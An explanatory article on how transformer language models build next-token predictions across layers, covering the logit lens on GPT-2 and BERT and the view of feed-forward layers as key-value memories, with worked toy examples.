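# How a transformer's next-token prediction builds up across its layers: evidence from the logit lens and from feed-forward layers read as key-value memories

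## How a transformer computes a next-token prediction

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. Given some text, a transformer assigns each item, or token, in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, the model picks one token, appends it to the text and runs again. The network is a stack of layers, and it outputs these probabilities only after the last one. Interpretability researchers have argued since 2020 that the prediction forms gradually across the layers. They apply the model's own output step to an intermediate state, a technique known as the logit lens, and often find a plausible next word, sometimes the one the model goes on to choose. Whether this shows the prediction forming depends on how the layers fit together.

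### From tokens to probabilities

A transformer's vocabulary is made up of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) examines two GPT-2 models, the smaller of which has 12 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A transformer first replaces each input token with its embedding, a learned vector that has 768 numbers in the smaller GPT-2 model. It then keeps one vector of this length for every position in the text. The vector at a position after a given layer is called the hidden state, and the model predicts the next token from the hidden state at the last position.

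Each layer changes the hidden state in two steps. The first, attention, is the only one that moves information between positions. For a given position, an attention head computes weights over that position and all earlier ones that add up to one. It multiplies the hidden states at those positions by learned matrices and outputs their weighted sum. Each layer has several heads running in parallel, and their outputs are added together. In a sentence that begins "The dogs in the yard", attention lets the plural "dogs" affect the choice between "is" and "are" four words later.

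The feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a first matrix to get a longer list of numbers (3,072 in the small GPT-2), passes each number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. Some researchers read this layer as a memory, with key vectors in the first matrix and value vectors in the second.

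The model adds each step's output to the existing hidden state, which a residual connection carries past the step. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and carries everything one layer passes to another. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

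Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and then scales and shifts each entry by learned constants. This keeps the numbers in a range where training is stable. Early transformers normalised each block's output, whereas modern ones normalise its input (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). A modern transformer therefore does not normalise the running total itself until the end of the stack. There the model normalises the last hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one output vector per vocabulary token. The dot product of the normalised hidden state with a token's output vector is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum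 of the exponentials.

### The last hidden state as a sum

Write h(l) for the hidden state after layer l, with h(0) for the embedding, and F for everything that the next layer computes, attention and feed-forward together. Then

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

F is a different function at each layer, and because of attention it also depends on the hidden states at earlier positions, which the notation leaves out. Substituting the equation into itself, from the last layer L down to the first, gives

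h(L) = h(0) + F(h(0)) + F(h(1)) + … + F(h(L−1))

The last hidden state is the embedding plus the output of every layer. Suppose for the moment that there is no final normalisation. Multiplication by the unembedding matrix W is linear, so it distributes over the sum:

W h(L) = W h(0) + W F(h(0)) + W F(h(1)) + … + W F(h(L−1))

Each term on the right is a list of numbers, one for every token in the vocabulary, and the terms add up to the final logits. Each layer's output therefore contributes a specific amount to the score of "dog" and another to the score of "cat". Ferrando and colleagues split the logits further, into contributions from individual attention heads and feed-forward layers.

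The term W h(0) is what a transformer with no layers would compute. Such a model's prediction depends only on the current token, so at best it can learn which tokens tend to follow which. Elhage and colleagues point out that the same term appears in every larger transformer, where it often helps predict pairs that general grammar does not explain, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

A toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens with two-dimensional output vectors: "dog" (1, 0), "cat" (0, 1) and "the" (1, 1). The hidden state starts at (0.5, 0.5). The first layer adds (0.5, −0.5) to it, and the second adds (1, −1).

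| State after | Hidden state | Logits: dog, cat, the | Probabilities: dog, cat, the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.27, 0.27, 0.45 |
| Layer 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 1 | 0.42, 0.16, 0.42 |
| Layer 2 | (2, −1) | 2, −1, 1 | 0.71, 0.04, 0.26 |

At first "the" leads. After the first layer "the" and "dog" are tied, and after the second "dog" is well ahead. The embedding contributes 0.5 to the final logit of "dog", the first layer 0.5 and the second layer 1, for a total of 2. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) describes the residual stream of a real model in the same way, as a path through the space of token embeddings with a distribution over tokens at every point.

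### What softmax and normalisation change

In the toy model, the logit of "the" stays at 1 through both layers, but its probability falls from 0.45 to 0.26 because softmax divides by a total that has grown. Geva and colleagues show that adding d to a token's logit multiplies its unnormalised probability by exp(d). The token's actual probability rises if this factor exceeds the average factor across the vocabulary, weighted by the probabilities before the update, and falls if it is below that average. Their further statement that a positive d increases the probability and a negative d decreases it therefore strictly holds only when the total stays the same. If a layer adds 1 to every logit, for example, no probability changes, and a token whose logit rises by 0.1 becomes less probable when the logits of its main rivals rise by 1.

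Normalisation complicates the sum. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear map, and the learned constants can be merged into the neighbouring matrices. In Elhage and colleagues' analysis, this leaves one difficulty, the division by a standard deviation that depends on the input. The final normalisation computes this standard deviation from the complete sum, so it scales every layer's contribution to the logits by a common factor that is unknown until all the layers have run. A layer that writes a very long vector therefore shrinks the contributions of all the others, whatever direction its vector points in.

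Some models, including Llama 2, use a simpler variant that does not subtract the mean and only divides by the root mean square of the entries. In the toy model, this would divide the last state (2, −1) by 1.58 and give "dog" a probability of 0.59 instead of 0.71. Dividing by a positive number cannot change the order of the tokens, though a learned constant added afterwards can. Each intermediate state is normalised by its own scale when decoded, so the difference between the decoded logits of two successive states is not exactly the contribution of the layer between them. Geva and colleagues leave normalisation out of their derivation but report checking separately that their findings hold with it included.

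### Measuring an intermediate prediction

Decoding a hidden state before the last layer gives an intermediate prediction, which is a probability distribution over every possible next token. Researchers can compare this prediction in several ways with the model's final output or with the token that actually comes next in the text.

Top-1 agreement is the share of positions where the intermediate and final predictions have the same most probable token. A token's rank is its place when all tokens are sorted from highest to lowest score. In the toy model, "dog" starts behind "the" and tied with "cat", then ends at rank 1. Neither measure reflects how confident a prediction is.

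KL divergence compares whole distributions. If p is the final distribution and q is the intermediate one, it is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all tokens. It is zero when the two are identical and large when q gives little probability to tokens that p favours. In the toy model, the divergence is 0.65 bits at the embedding, 0.26 after the first layer and zero after the second. Swapping p and q changes the value at the embedding to 0.80 bits.

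Perplexity measures how well a prediction matches the actual text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the true next token, so a model that always split its probability equally among four tokens, one of them the true token, would have a perplexity of 4. If the next word in the text is "dog", the three toy states have perplexities of about 3.6, 2.4 and 1.4. An intermediate prediction can have a low KL divergence but a high perplexity at the same position if it closely matches a final prediction that is wrong.

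### Refinement as an older idea

The idea that stacked layers might improve an estimate step by step came from work on residual networks for image recognition, which have the same additive form as transformers, and was later applied to language models. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) made the idea precise in terms of the loss, the measure of output error that training tries to lower. If each block adds only a small vector to the hidden state, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the final loss as the loss at an earlier state plus, for each later block, the dot product of its output with the gradient of the loss at the state the block receives. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training therefore tends to make these dot products negative, so each block comes to move the hidden state in a direction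 that lowers the loss somewhat.

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images, Jastrzębski and colleagues found the predicted negative sign for all blocks, most strongly in the higher ones. In two of the four architectures they tested, however, the first few blocks changed the state by up to twice its original length, and deleting the first one ruined the network's accuracy, while deleting most of the higher blocks made little difference. They concluded that the lower blocks mainly build new representations and the higher ones refine them. When they attached the classifier after each block of the last stage, accuracy rose slowly from block to block, and much of the improvement came from images that had been narrowly misclassified.

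Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, repeated the gradient measurement on Pythia 6.9B, an open language model with 32 layers, over roughly 16 million tokens of text. At every layer, the cosine between the layer's update and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time, and its size never exceeded 0.05. Such values are far larger than chance would produce in a space of over eight million dimensions (the measurement treats a whole sequence of hidden states as one vector), but they are still small. At a cosine of 0.05, a quarter of one percent of the update's squared length lies along the gradient. The result supports a consistent drift toward lower loss but does not show what the rest of each update does.

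*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) describes a network with refinement built into its architecture. The network applies the same block repeatedly, revising the vectors at all positions on each pass, and an optional halting mechanism lets each position stop when it needs no more passes. On a set of simple question-answering tasks, the average number of passes was 2.3 when the answer depended on one supporting fact, 3.1 for two and 3.8 for three, with a wide spread around each figure. In an ordinary transformer, the layers have different weights and every token passes through all of them. Nothing in the design makes layer 20 continue the work of layer 19, so the idea that the layers refine a prediction is a hypothesis about what training produces.

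### What the sum leaves open

The residual sum holds for every network with this architecture, including an untrained one with random weights, so it is not in itself evidence for the hypothesis. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in *Formulation*, a set of university course notes, move the unembedding matrix inside the sum, as above, and conclude that one can see what is happening in terms of logits at any point along the residual stream. The algebra guarantees that these logits can be computed, but it cannot show that they mean anything before the last layer.

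In the toy model, for example, suppose the first layer instead adds (−3, 3) and the second adds (4.5, −4.5). The updates still take the starting state (0.5, 0.5) to the final state (2, −1), so "dog" still gets a probability of 0.71. But the hidden state after the first layer is (−2.5, 3.5), which decodes to a probability of 0.92 for "cat". "Cat" may briefly have been the model's leading prediction. It is equally possible that the first layer used that direction to store something for the second, and that the resemblance to the output vector of "cat" is an accident. Elhage and colleagues observe that the embeddings and output vectors mostly occupy a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves real models ample room for such storage. The residual sum also holds in GPT-Neo and BLOOM, two families of open language models, yet Belrose and colleagues could not get plausible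 predictions from these models' intermediate states with the logit lens.

The case for gradual prediction therefore rests on experiments, and three questions help to sort them.

An observer can test whether the token the model finally predicts is readable before the last layer by decoding hidden states from real text and applying the measures above at each layer. A positive result shows that the information is present in a form the decoder can pick up, and at what depth.

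The sum gives every layer a direct contribution to each logit, but a layer also affects the logits indirectly, because later layers compute their outputs from a state that includes its output. A layer could therefore contribute almost nothing directly and still be essential to the prediction. Evidence that layer outputs act as updates to token scores has to connect the direct contributions to changes in the ranking, for example by showing that the tokens that rise to the top are those whose scores the layers raised.

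A decoder can pick up a pattern in the hidden state that correlates with the final token but that later layers do not use. Belrose and colleagues raise this concern about trained decoders, which can rely on features unrelated to the model's performance. Testing whether later layers use the pattern requires an intervention, in which researchers change that pattern in the hidden state, run the remaining layers, and check whether the output changes to match.

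## Reading GPT-2's intermediate layers with its output matrix

The claim that a transformer's prediction forms gradually goes back largely to *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist. Most earlier work on the inside of transformers had concentrated on what attention heads attend to. nostalgebraist decoded the hidden states of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, with the model's own output matrix, a technique nostalgebraist called the logit lens. Many intermediate states already gave plausible next words.

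### How the decoding works

nostalgebraist used the largest GPT-2, which has 1,558 million parameters, 48 layers, hidden states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. GPT-2 uses a single matrix, W, both to embed tokens and as its unembedding matrix. W has one row of 1,600 numbers per token.

Both ends of the stack therefore have a known reading in terms of tokens. The embedding decodes to roughly the input token itself, and the last hidden state decodes to the model's prediction. nostalgebraist wanted to know whether the vectors in between, such as the output of the 12th or the 33rd layer, also decode to something sensible. The procedure has four steps:

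1. Run a passage through the model once and save the hidden state h(l) at every position after every layer l.
2. Normalise each saved vector.
3. Multiply it by W to get one logit per vocabulary token.
4. Apply softmax to get a probability distribution, the intermediate prediction.

As a formula, this is

p(l) = softmax(W · norm(h(l)))

If the formula includes the model's full final normalisation, it gives the model's actual output when l is the last layer. For an earlier layer, it gives the output the model would produce if every later layer added zero to the residual stream. The decoder has no trained parts of its own, so it cannot itself have learned to predict the next word.

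Versions of the method differ in the second step. nostalgebraist took the vectors after they were divided by the standard deviation but before the learned constants scaled and shifted each entry. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, uses the model's complete final normalisation. The formula in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), has no normalisation. The learned constants can change the order of the tokens, so logit lens results from two papers may differ slightly in the top token at the same layer.

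### Three views of one passage

The main example in *interpreting GPT* comes from the middle of the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. GPT-2 could not have memorised this text because the paper is newer than the model. nostalgebraist plotted two consecutive stretches of ten tokens, with all the preceding text available to the model. At each position, the decoded prediction is for the next token.

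A grid shows the most probable token at each position for every second layer. The early guesses were mostly wrong, but many made some sense. After "GPT-3, an", they included "enormous" and "massive", while the text continues with "autoregressive". One position later, after the fragment "aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which would complete the word "autoreceptor". Later layers changed it to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", an early guess was "million". Later layers predicted a comma, but the text continues with "billion".

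"Million" is incorrect, though it is the right kind of word. The comma that replaced it is also incorrect, though it would fit a number such as 175,000. In the post, predictions "converge" when they approach the model's own final output, which may be further from the actual text than an earlier guess.

Looking only at the top token leaves out the rest of the distribution, so nostalgebraist also tracked the rank of the model's final choice at each layer. In most cases this token was already among the leading candidates by the middle layers, even when another token ranked higher. A token placed at random in the vocabulary of 50,257 would rank about 25,000th on average. The rank is stronger evidence than the grid because it does not depend on a reader's judgment of which guesses are reasonable.

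The third view uses the KL divergence between the final and intermediate predictions. After the first layer, the divergence fell fairly smoothly towards zero and was often small well before the last layer.

nostalgebraist described a typical order in these plots. The earliest layers sometimes decode to nonsense. Later layers give shallow guesses, which are words of the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses that the last layers refine. Some of these phases were missing at some positions. The post gives no averages, so it does not show how often predictions follow this order or at what depth the final token usually becomes the top guess.

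### The input token after the first layer

nostalgebraist had expected the early layers to decode mostly to the input and the late layers mostly to the output, with a gradual change in the middle. This would be a natural arrangement, because each position has two jobs. It has to produce a prediction of the next token, and it has to hold information about its own token that later positions can read through attention. But the decoded states almost never looked like the input. After a single layer, the KL divergence from the final prediction had dropped abruptly, and from there it declined smoothly. The post concluded that GPT-2 immediately converts its inputs into a very different representation and then refines that into a prediction.

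This drop is so large partly because of the measure used. The embedding decodes to a distribution with nearly all its probability on the input token, which is seldom the right next word. That leaves almost none for the tokens that are likely in the final prediction, so the divergence at the embedding was far above 30, the top of the plot's colour scale. For a uniform distribution, which contains no information about the text, the divergence is the logarithm of the vocabulary size minus the entropy (the spread) of the final prediction. That is at most 10.8 with natural logarithms, or 15.6 in bits. A first layer that only erased the input token would therefore also have produced a steep drop.

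KL divergence is asymmetric and does not obey the triangle inequality, so it is not a distance, and a large drop followed by small ones does not mean that the prediction jumped and then moved steadily along a path. Two commenters, Gurkenglas and algon33, suggested measuring the divergence from the input instead, and nostalgebraist added the results to the post. Because the embedding's distribution puts nearly all its probability on the input token, its divergence from a later prediction is roughly the negative logarithm of the probability that prediction gives to the input token. This measure also jumped after the first layer, but by far less, and it never reached 30.

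The input token's rank fell quickly after the first layer but often stayed in the hundreds or thousands. A rank of 1,000 is within the top 2 percent of the vocabulary, so many of these states kept some trace of the input in a form that W can decode. How much they kept depended on context. Three commas in the passage had very different ranks from layer to layer, although they are the same token.

Another commenter did not find the jump surprising. The embedding depends on one token, so any prediction made from it alone must be poor. The first layer's attention can bring in hundreds of words of context, so the largest improvement should come there. This argument explains the move towards the final prediction well, but it explains less well why the input token loses its top rank so early. GPT-2's shared matrix makes the embedding decode to the input token, and some layer has to remove that token's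 high score before the end, but a late layer could do this.

*Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one attention head in the smallest GPT-2 (12 layers), points to a further reason. It describes the first feed-forward layer as re-encoding each token. After the first layer, the model identifies tokens at other positions mainly by this new encoding, which the paper calls the effective embedding.

The head also uses information outside the effective embedding. In cases where the head was most useful, restricting its input at the attended tokens to this encoding lowered its attention to them by a median of 0.09, against an average of 0.21. Still, the results suggest that the post's term "input discarding" is misleading, at least for the small model. The token's identity survives the first layer in a form that differs from its row in W, so decoding with W gives a low score to a token that later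 layers can still identify.

### A copied word that appears late

Copying is a hard case for a model that seems to discard its inputs, because it has to reproduce an earlier token exactly. nostalgebraist tested it with a text that begins "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter" and continues "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" as the next word, but "plasma" ranked poorly through most of the layers and rose to the top only in the very last ones.

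This surprised nostalgebraist, because the phrase "when people say" occurs twice word for word, so a simple rule of continuing any repetition would give "plasma" at once. The post's first interpretation was that the model scrambles the pattern and later recovers it another way. The addendum supports a simpler explanation. At the position where "plasma" first occurs, the word kept a very high rank in the decoded states through the layers. Decoding only the last position would not show that the word was still available there. An attention head can copy information from that earlier position to the end of the text, and if the heads that do so are in late layers, "plasma" will be missing from the last position until then.

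nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later layers can copy them. A counterexample came from the GPT-3 abstract itself, where the model did not preserve "G" and "PT" nearly as well, even though this was the first time they had appeared. In another test, on text that repeated itself exactly, the repetition showed in the upper half of the network, while the lower half gave no sign of it even after several rounds.

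The depth at which a copied word appears seems to vary with the pattern. Barez and colleagues give the example of a 12-layer model reading the sequence A B C A B, where the token C may enter the top 20 at layer 6 and then climb to first place. With more complex linguistic patterns, they write, the early and middle layers may spread probability over many tokens before the last few layers concentrate it on one.

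The plasma example therefore limits the claim of gradual refinement. In most layers, the leading candidates at the last position were words other than the final answer, so successive layers were not strengthening a candidate that already led.

### Why the decoding works at all

One could easily design a network for which the logit lens fails. nostalgebraist imagined a model that computes the same outputs as GPT-2 but in which each layer first rotates the vector it receives. A rotation preserves all the information, and later layers could account for it, but the intermediate vectors would no longer line up with the rows of W. In the toy model of the previous section, the state after the first layer is (1, 0), which gives "dog" and "the" a logit of 1 and "cat" a logit of 0. A quarter turn takes it to (0, 1), which gives "cat" and "the" a logit of 1 and "dog" a logit of 0. If the second layer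 undid the turn before adding its update, the final prediction would not change.

The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 does not behave like this. One is the residual connections, which let a layer leave the hidden state unchanged by adding zero. To make the quarter turn in the toy model, a layer would have to add (−1, 1), a vector about 1.4 times as long as the state itself. There is no reason for training to produce such a large update at every layer unless the change of directions brings some benefit.

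The other reason is weight decay, a common training method that penalises the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a computation needs a total change of 48 units and each layer's contribution equals one of its weights. A single layer making the whole change would need a weight of 48, for a penalty of 2,304. If 48 layers contribute one unit each, the penalty is only 48. Weight decay thus favours many small changes over one large one. The example is idealised, since the layers of a real transformer are nonlinear and do different things.

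Together the two reasons would explain why nearby layers use similar directions and why the decoded predictions change smoothly. But the change at the start should then be smooth too, so nostalgebraist found the abrupt loss of the input token puzzling. nostalgebraist also considers whether the model represents a token like "plasma" by the words that usually follow it. If so, the earliest states should decode to guesses made without any context. Sometimes they did, but just as often they decoded to something unrelated, such as "Garland". Each layer would also have to learn separately how to recover the token from those words, because each layer has its own weights.

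### The same technique in BERT

A commenter later pointed out that a paper from January 2020 had already used essentially the same technique. Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, applied BERT's output layer to the hidden states of every earlier layer, with no extra training. BERT is a transformer trained to fill in missing tokens in a sentence, using the text on both sides of each gap.

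Kao and colleagues' method is close to the logit lens. Both take an output layer that was trained only on the last hidden state and apply it unchanged to earlier ones. BERT's output layer is slightly more complex than GPT-2's single matrix because it includes a hidden layer. Kao and colleagues decoded sentences with no masked tokens and counted how many input tokens the output layer recovered at each depth.

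On a set of sentences for sentiment classification, decoding the intermediate layers of most BERT-family models recovered more than 80 percent of the input tokens. BERT-large, the larger standard version, was an exception. In one example, with the input "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements", two of the twelve layers reproduced the sentence exactly, and most of the others changed only a word or two. The embeddings, before any layer had run, gave a worse result than the middle layers.

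The same kind of decoding thus gave nearly opposite results for GPT-2 and BERT. The input token soon stops being readable in GPT-2 but stays readable throughout the layers of most BERT models. Much of this difference comes from training. GPT-2 is trained to output the next token at each position, while BERT is trained to output the token that belongs at that position, which is the input itself when nothing is hidden. Because an unhidden token doesn't need to be predicted, high accuracy in BERT's middle layers is weak evidence of gradual prediction. Kao and colleagues showed before nostalgebraist that an output layer can decode states it never received in training, but the finding about next-word predictions comes from nostalgebraist's later post.

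Kao and colleagues doubted that residual connections and layer normalisation could account for the whole effect, because BERT-base and BERT-large have both features yet differ greatly in accuracy, especially in the earlier layers. Residual connections may make it easy for a network to keep the same directions from layer to layer, but they do not guarantee that it will learn to do so.

### Limits of the evidence

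*interpreting GPT* shows results for a few passages, which nostalgebraist chose, and for one family of models. It does not report results over a large body of text or compare the plots with those from an untrained network. A 2021 notebook extended the method to other models, including GPT-Neo, on which the plain logit lens mostly fails.

Striking examples are easy to find with the logit lens, but generalising from them is harder. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which thirteen philosophy students tried the method on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Of the ten who completed the exercise, nine found something potentially interesting. One gave the model a list of male and female word pairs ending in "pilot:" and saw "steward" rank highly in several intermediate layers, although the last layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".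 The student wondered whether gender stereotypes appear in the middle layers but did not see how to draw a general conclusion from such cases.

The logit lens is especially difficult to use on early layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, warns that the decoded probabilities can be poorly calibrated because training never requires an intermediate state to work with the unembedding matrix. It applies the lens only to the last ten layers. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), which looks for hidden computation while a model processes meaningless filler tokens, calls the lens a coarse readout and restricts it to the second half of the layers. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes a well-documented failure in the middle layers too.

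This affects the order that nostalgebraist described. If an early state decodes to nonsense, the logit lens cannot show whether the model has not yet formed any prediction at that depth or has formed one in directions that W does not match. Information can also be present when the logit lens scores poorly. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026), a trained linear decoder recovered counts almost perfectly from averaged hidden states, while the logit lens was right at most 23.4 percent of the time on the same states.

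Even a correct reading of an early layer doesn't show whether later layers use that information. *Beyond the Training Horizon* classes such readings as "representational rather than causal evidence" and pairs them with interventions on the hidden states, whereas the 2020 post includes no interventions.

Lincroft and colleagues decoded the state at the word "Tower" after layer 20 in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. When they copied this state into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". The later layers clearly used something in the copied state, but the answer they produced had ranked only third when that state was decoded.

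## Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

The logit lens shows what an observer can read from the residual stream at a given depth, but not which parts of the model put it there. The feed-forward layers are a likely source because they hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's non-embedding parameters. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that each of these layers works as a memory that compares its input with thousands of stored patterns and adds together the vectors paired with the patterns that match. The 2022 study of GPT-2 by Geva, Caciularu and colleagues is a follow-up to this work.

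### The layer as a lookup

Without its bias terms, a feed-forward layer computes

FF(x) = f(x Kᵀ) V

where x is the input vector, f is the nonlinear function, and K and V are the layer's two weight matrices. Row i of K is a key vector, k(i), and row i of V is its value vector, v(i). The dot product of x and k(i) measures how well the input matches the key. Applying f to this number gives the memory coefficient m(i), and the output is a weighted sum of the value vectors:

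FF(x) = m(1) v(1) + m(2) v(2) + …, with m(i) = f(x · k(i))

Geva and colleagues call each key-value pair a memory cell, and many later papers call it a neuron. Attention also has keys and values, but it computes them from the text, whereas those in feed-forward layers are fixed once training ends.

The second layer of the toy model received the state (1, 0) and added (1, −1). A feed-forward layer with two cells can produce this update if attention adds nothing and f is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

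| Cell | Key | Coefficient for input (1, 0) | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, −0.5) | (1, −0.5) |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 2 | (0, −0.25) | (0, −0.5) |
| Sum | | | | (1, −1) |

An older component, the neural memory of 2015, has nearly the same formula:

MN(x) = softmax(x Kᵀ) V

The only difference is the function applied to the matches. Softmax makes the coefficients add up to one, so the output is always an average of the value vectors. In the toy layer, softmax would give the two cells weights of 0.27 and 0.73. The update would then be (0.27, −0.32), and the final probability of "dog" would be 0.52 instead of 0.71. With ReLU, each coefficient depends only on its own key, and if no key matches, the layer adds nothing. For the input (−1, 0), both ReLU coefficients are zero, but a softmax memory would still add (0.73, −0.43).

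In *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) had already pointed out that replacing ReLU with softmax and dropping the biases turns a feed-forward layer into attention over a fixed set of vectors. They then built a transformer with no feed-forward layers, in which each attention head attends to both the preceding text and a set of learned key-value pairs. When predicting Wikipedia text character by character, this model scored 0.98 bits per character with 114 million parameters. A conventional transformer with the same kind of adjustable attention span needed 209 million parameters for that score. The new model performed poorly without the learned pairs. Keeping separate feed-forward layers and only replacing ReLU with softmax also worked less well than the combined design.

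These results show that a network can do without feed-forward layers if it has an explicit memory of this kind. As Geva and colleagues remark, the results reveal little about what the feed-forward layers of an ordinary transformer store. The formula doesn't reveal this either, because, like the residual sum, it also holds for an untrained network. Whether "memory" is a useful description depends on what the keys match and what the values contain.

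### What the keys match

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. Each layer has 4,096 cells, for a total of 65,536. They sampled ten keys per layer at random. For each of these 160 keys, they computed the memory coefficient for every prefix of every sentence in the training set and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients. The sentence "I love dogs", for example, has the prefixes "I", "I love" and "I love dogs".

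Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 prefixes. They labelled each pattern as shallow, such as a repeated word or phrase, or semantic, such as a shared topic. They found at least one pattern for every key, with an average of 3.6 per key, and 65 to 80 percent of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern.

Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9 and semantic ones in layers 10 to 16. One key in layer 1 matched text ending in "substitutes". A key in layer 6 matched military text ending in "base" or "bases", a pattern that is partly shallow and partly semantic. A key in layer 16 matched sentences that were about television shows but had no wording in common.

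The full list for one key in layer 5 shows the kind of prefixes the annotators saw. Of its 25 prefixes, 21 end in the word "press", but some are about pressing a button and others about journalists. Another is about news but doesn't contain the word. The remaining three fitted no pattern. Two of them end in "switched", but a pattern needed at least three prefixes to count. The key responds mainly to the written form of "press", across several of its meanings.

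In a second test, which needed no annotators, Geva and colleagues took the 50 strongest prefixes for each of 1,600 randomly chosen keys and removed the first token, the last token or a random one. Removing the last token changed the key's coefficient more than removing the first, but the effect of removing the last token was smaller in the upper layers. This supports the view that patterns shift from shallow to semantic in higher layers, since removing the final word should break the match for a key that responds to that word but not for one that responds to a topic.

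The annotations are weaker evidence. Only one person labelled each key, so agreement between annotators can't be measured, and a pattern needed to cover only three of the 25 prefixes. Prefixes with the same last word may well have similar states in the lower layers, and if they do, a random direction could also retrieve groups of similar prefixes. Geva and colleagues considered three matches unlikely among randomly drawn sentences, but they did not repeat the experiment with random directions or an untrained network.

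The 25 prefixes that activate a cell most strongly are also a tiny fraction of all the prefixes that activate it. In the same model, 10 to 50 percent of a layer's cells are active at a typical position, so the average cell must be active on millions of training prefixes. A clear pattern in the top 25 doesn't show what the cell does on the rest.

### What the values contain

A value vector has the same length as the hidden state, so the unembedding matrix can decode it into a ranking of tokens, as the logit lens does with a hidden state. Multiplying the vector by a positive coefficient does not change that ranking. Geva and colleagues could therefore find each value's top-ranked token without knowing how strongly its key had matched.

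"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" compares each value's top token with the word that followed the prefix that most strongly activated the corresponding key. In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never agreed. From layer 11, the agreement rate rose quickly, reaching 3.5 percent. A random guess from the model's vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens would be right 0.0004 percent of the time.

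The highest rate is therefore about 9,000 times chance, but it represents only about 140 of the 4,096 cells in a layer. Using a uniform guess as the baseline also makes it easier for the hypothesis to look right. About one word in twenty of English text is "the", so values that favour common words could account for some of the agreement above that baseline. Pairing each value with the strongest prefix of some other cell would have given a better baseline.

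The figure would probably be low even if the account is right, because the test requires an exact match with one word after one prefix, and many semantic patterns have no single likely continuation. A key that matches text about television shows could have a value that raises the scores of dozens of suitable words and still fail the test. A less strict test measured how highly the value ranked the word that followed. The ranking improved through the layers, although some words still ranked near the bottom of the vocabulary.

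Geva and colleagues also took the 100 values that gave the highest probability to a single token, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. They compared each value's top token with the words that followed the 50 prefixes that most strongly activated the corresponding key. For 46 of the 100 values, at least one prefix continued with the top token, and for the other 54, none did. The number of matching prefixes varied widely. For a value in layer 15 whose top token is "part", 46 of the 50 prefixes continue with that word, as in "owing in large part". For a value in layer 12 whose top token is "jail", only two do.

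The near-zero agreement in the lower layers is as ambiguous as an early hidden state that decodes to nonsense. Geva and colleagues suggest that these layers may use different directions from those used at the output. They also note that a single shared set of directions would be more natural if the model only looked up values and added them, so attention may be involved. Alternatively, the lower values may hold information for later layers, such as the topic or the part of speech, rather than a guess at the next word.

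### How cells combine within a layer

A typical input activates hundreds of cells or more in a layer, so the readable ones explain less of the layer's output than they would if only one or two were active. Geva and colleagues tested 4,000 random prefixes from text the model had not been trained on and found that between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's cells were active, or roughly 400 to 2,000, with the lowest share around layer 10. In every layer, the top token of the combined output differed from the top token of every single cell in at least about 68 percent of cases.

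Simple addition can produce this result. In the toy vocabulary, "dog" has the output vector (1, 0), "cat" (0, 1) and "the" (1, 1). A value of (1, −0.2) favours "dog", with logits of 1 for "dog", −0.2 for "cat" and 0.8 for "the". A value of (−0.2, 1) favours "cat", with logits of −0.2, 1 and 0.8 in the same order. Their sum, (0.8, 0.8), favours "the", with a logit of 1.6 for "the" and 0.8 for each of the others. Although "the" ranks second under each value, it ranks first under the sum because neither value gives it a negative logit.

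When at least one cell agreed with the layer, 60 percent of the target words were very common, such as "the" or "of", and 43 percent of the prefixes had fewer than five tokens. Geva and colleagues suggest that single cells may store very common patterns whole. They define the comparison over all 4,096 cells, whether active or not, so some of the matches may be coincidences, and the true share of composed outputs may be higher than 68 percent.

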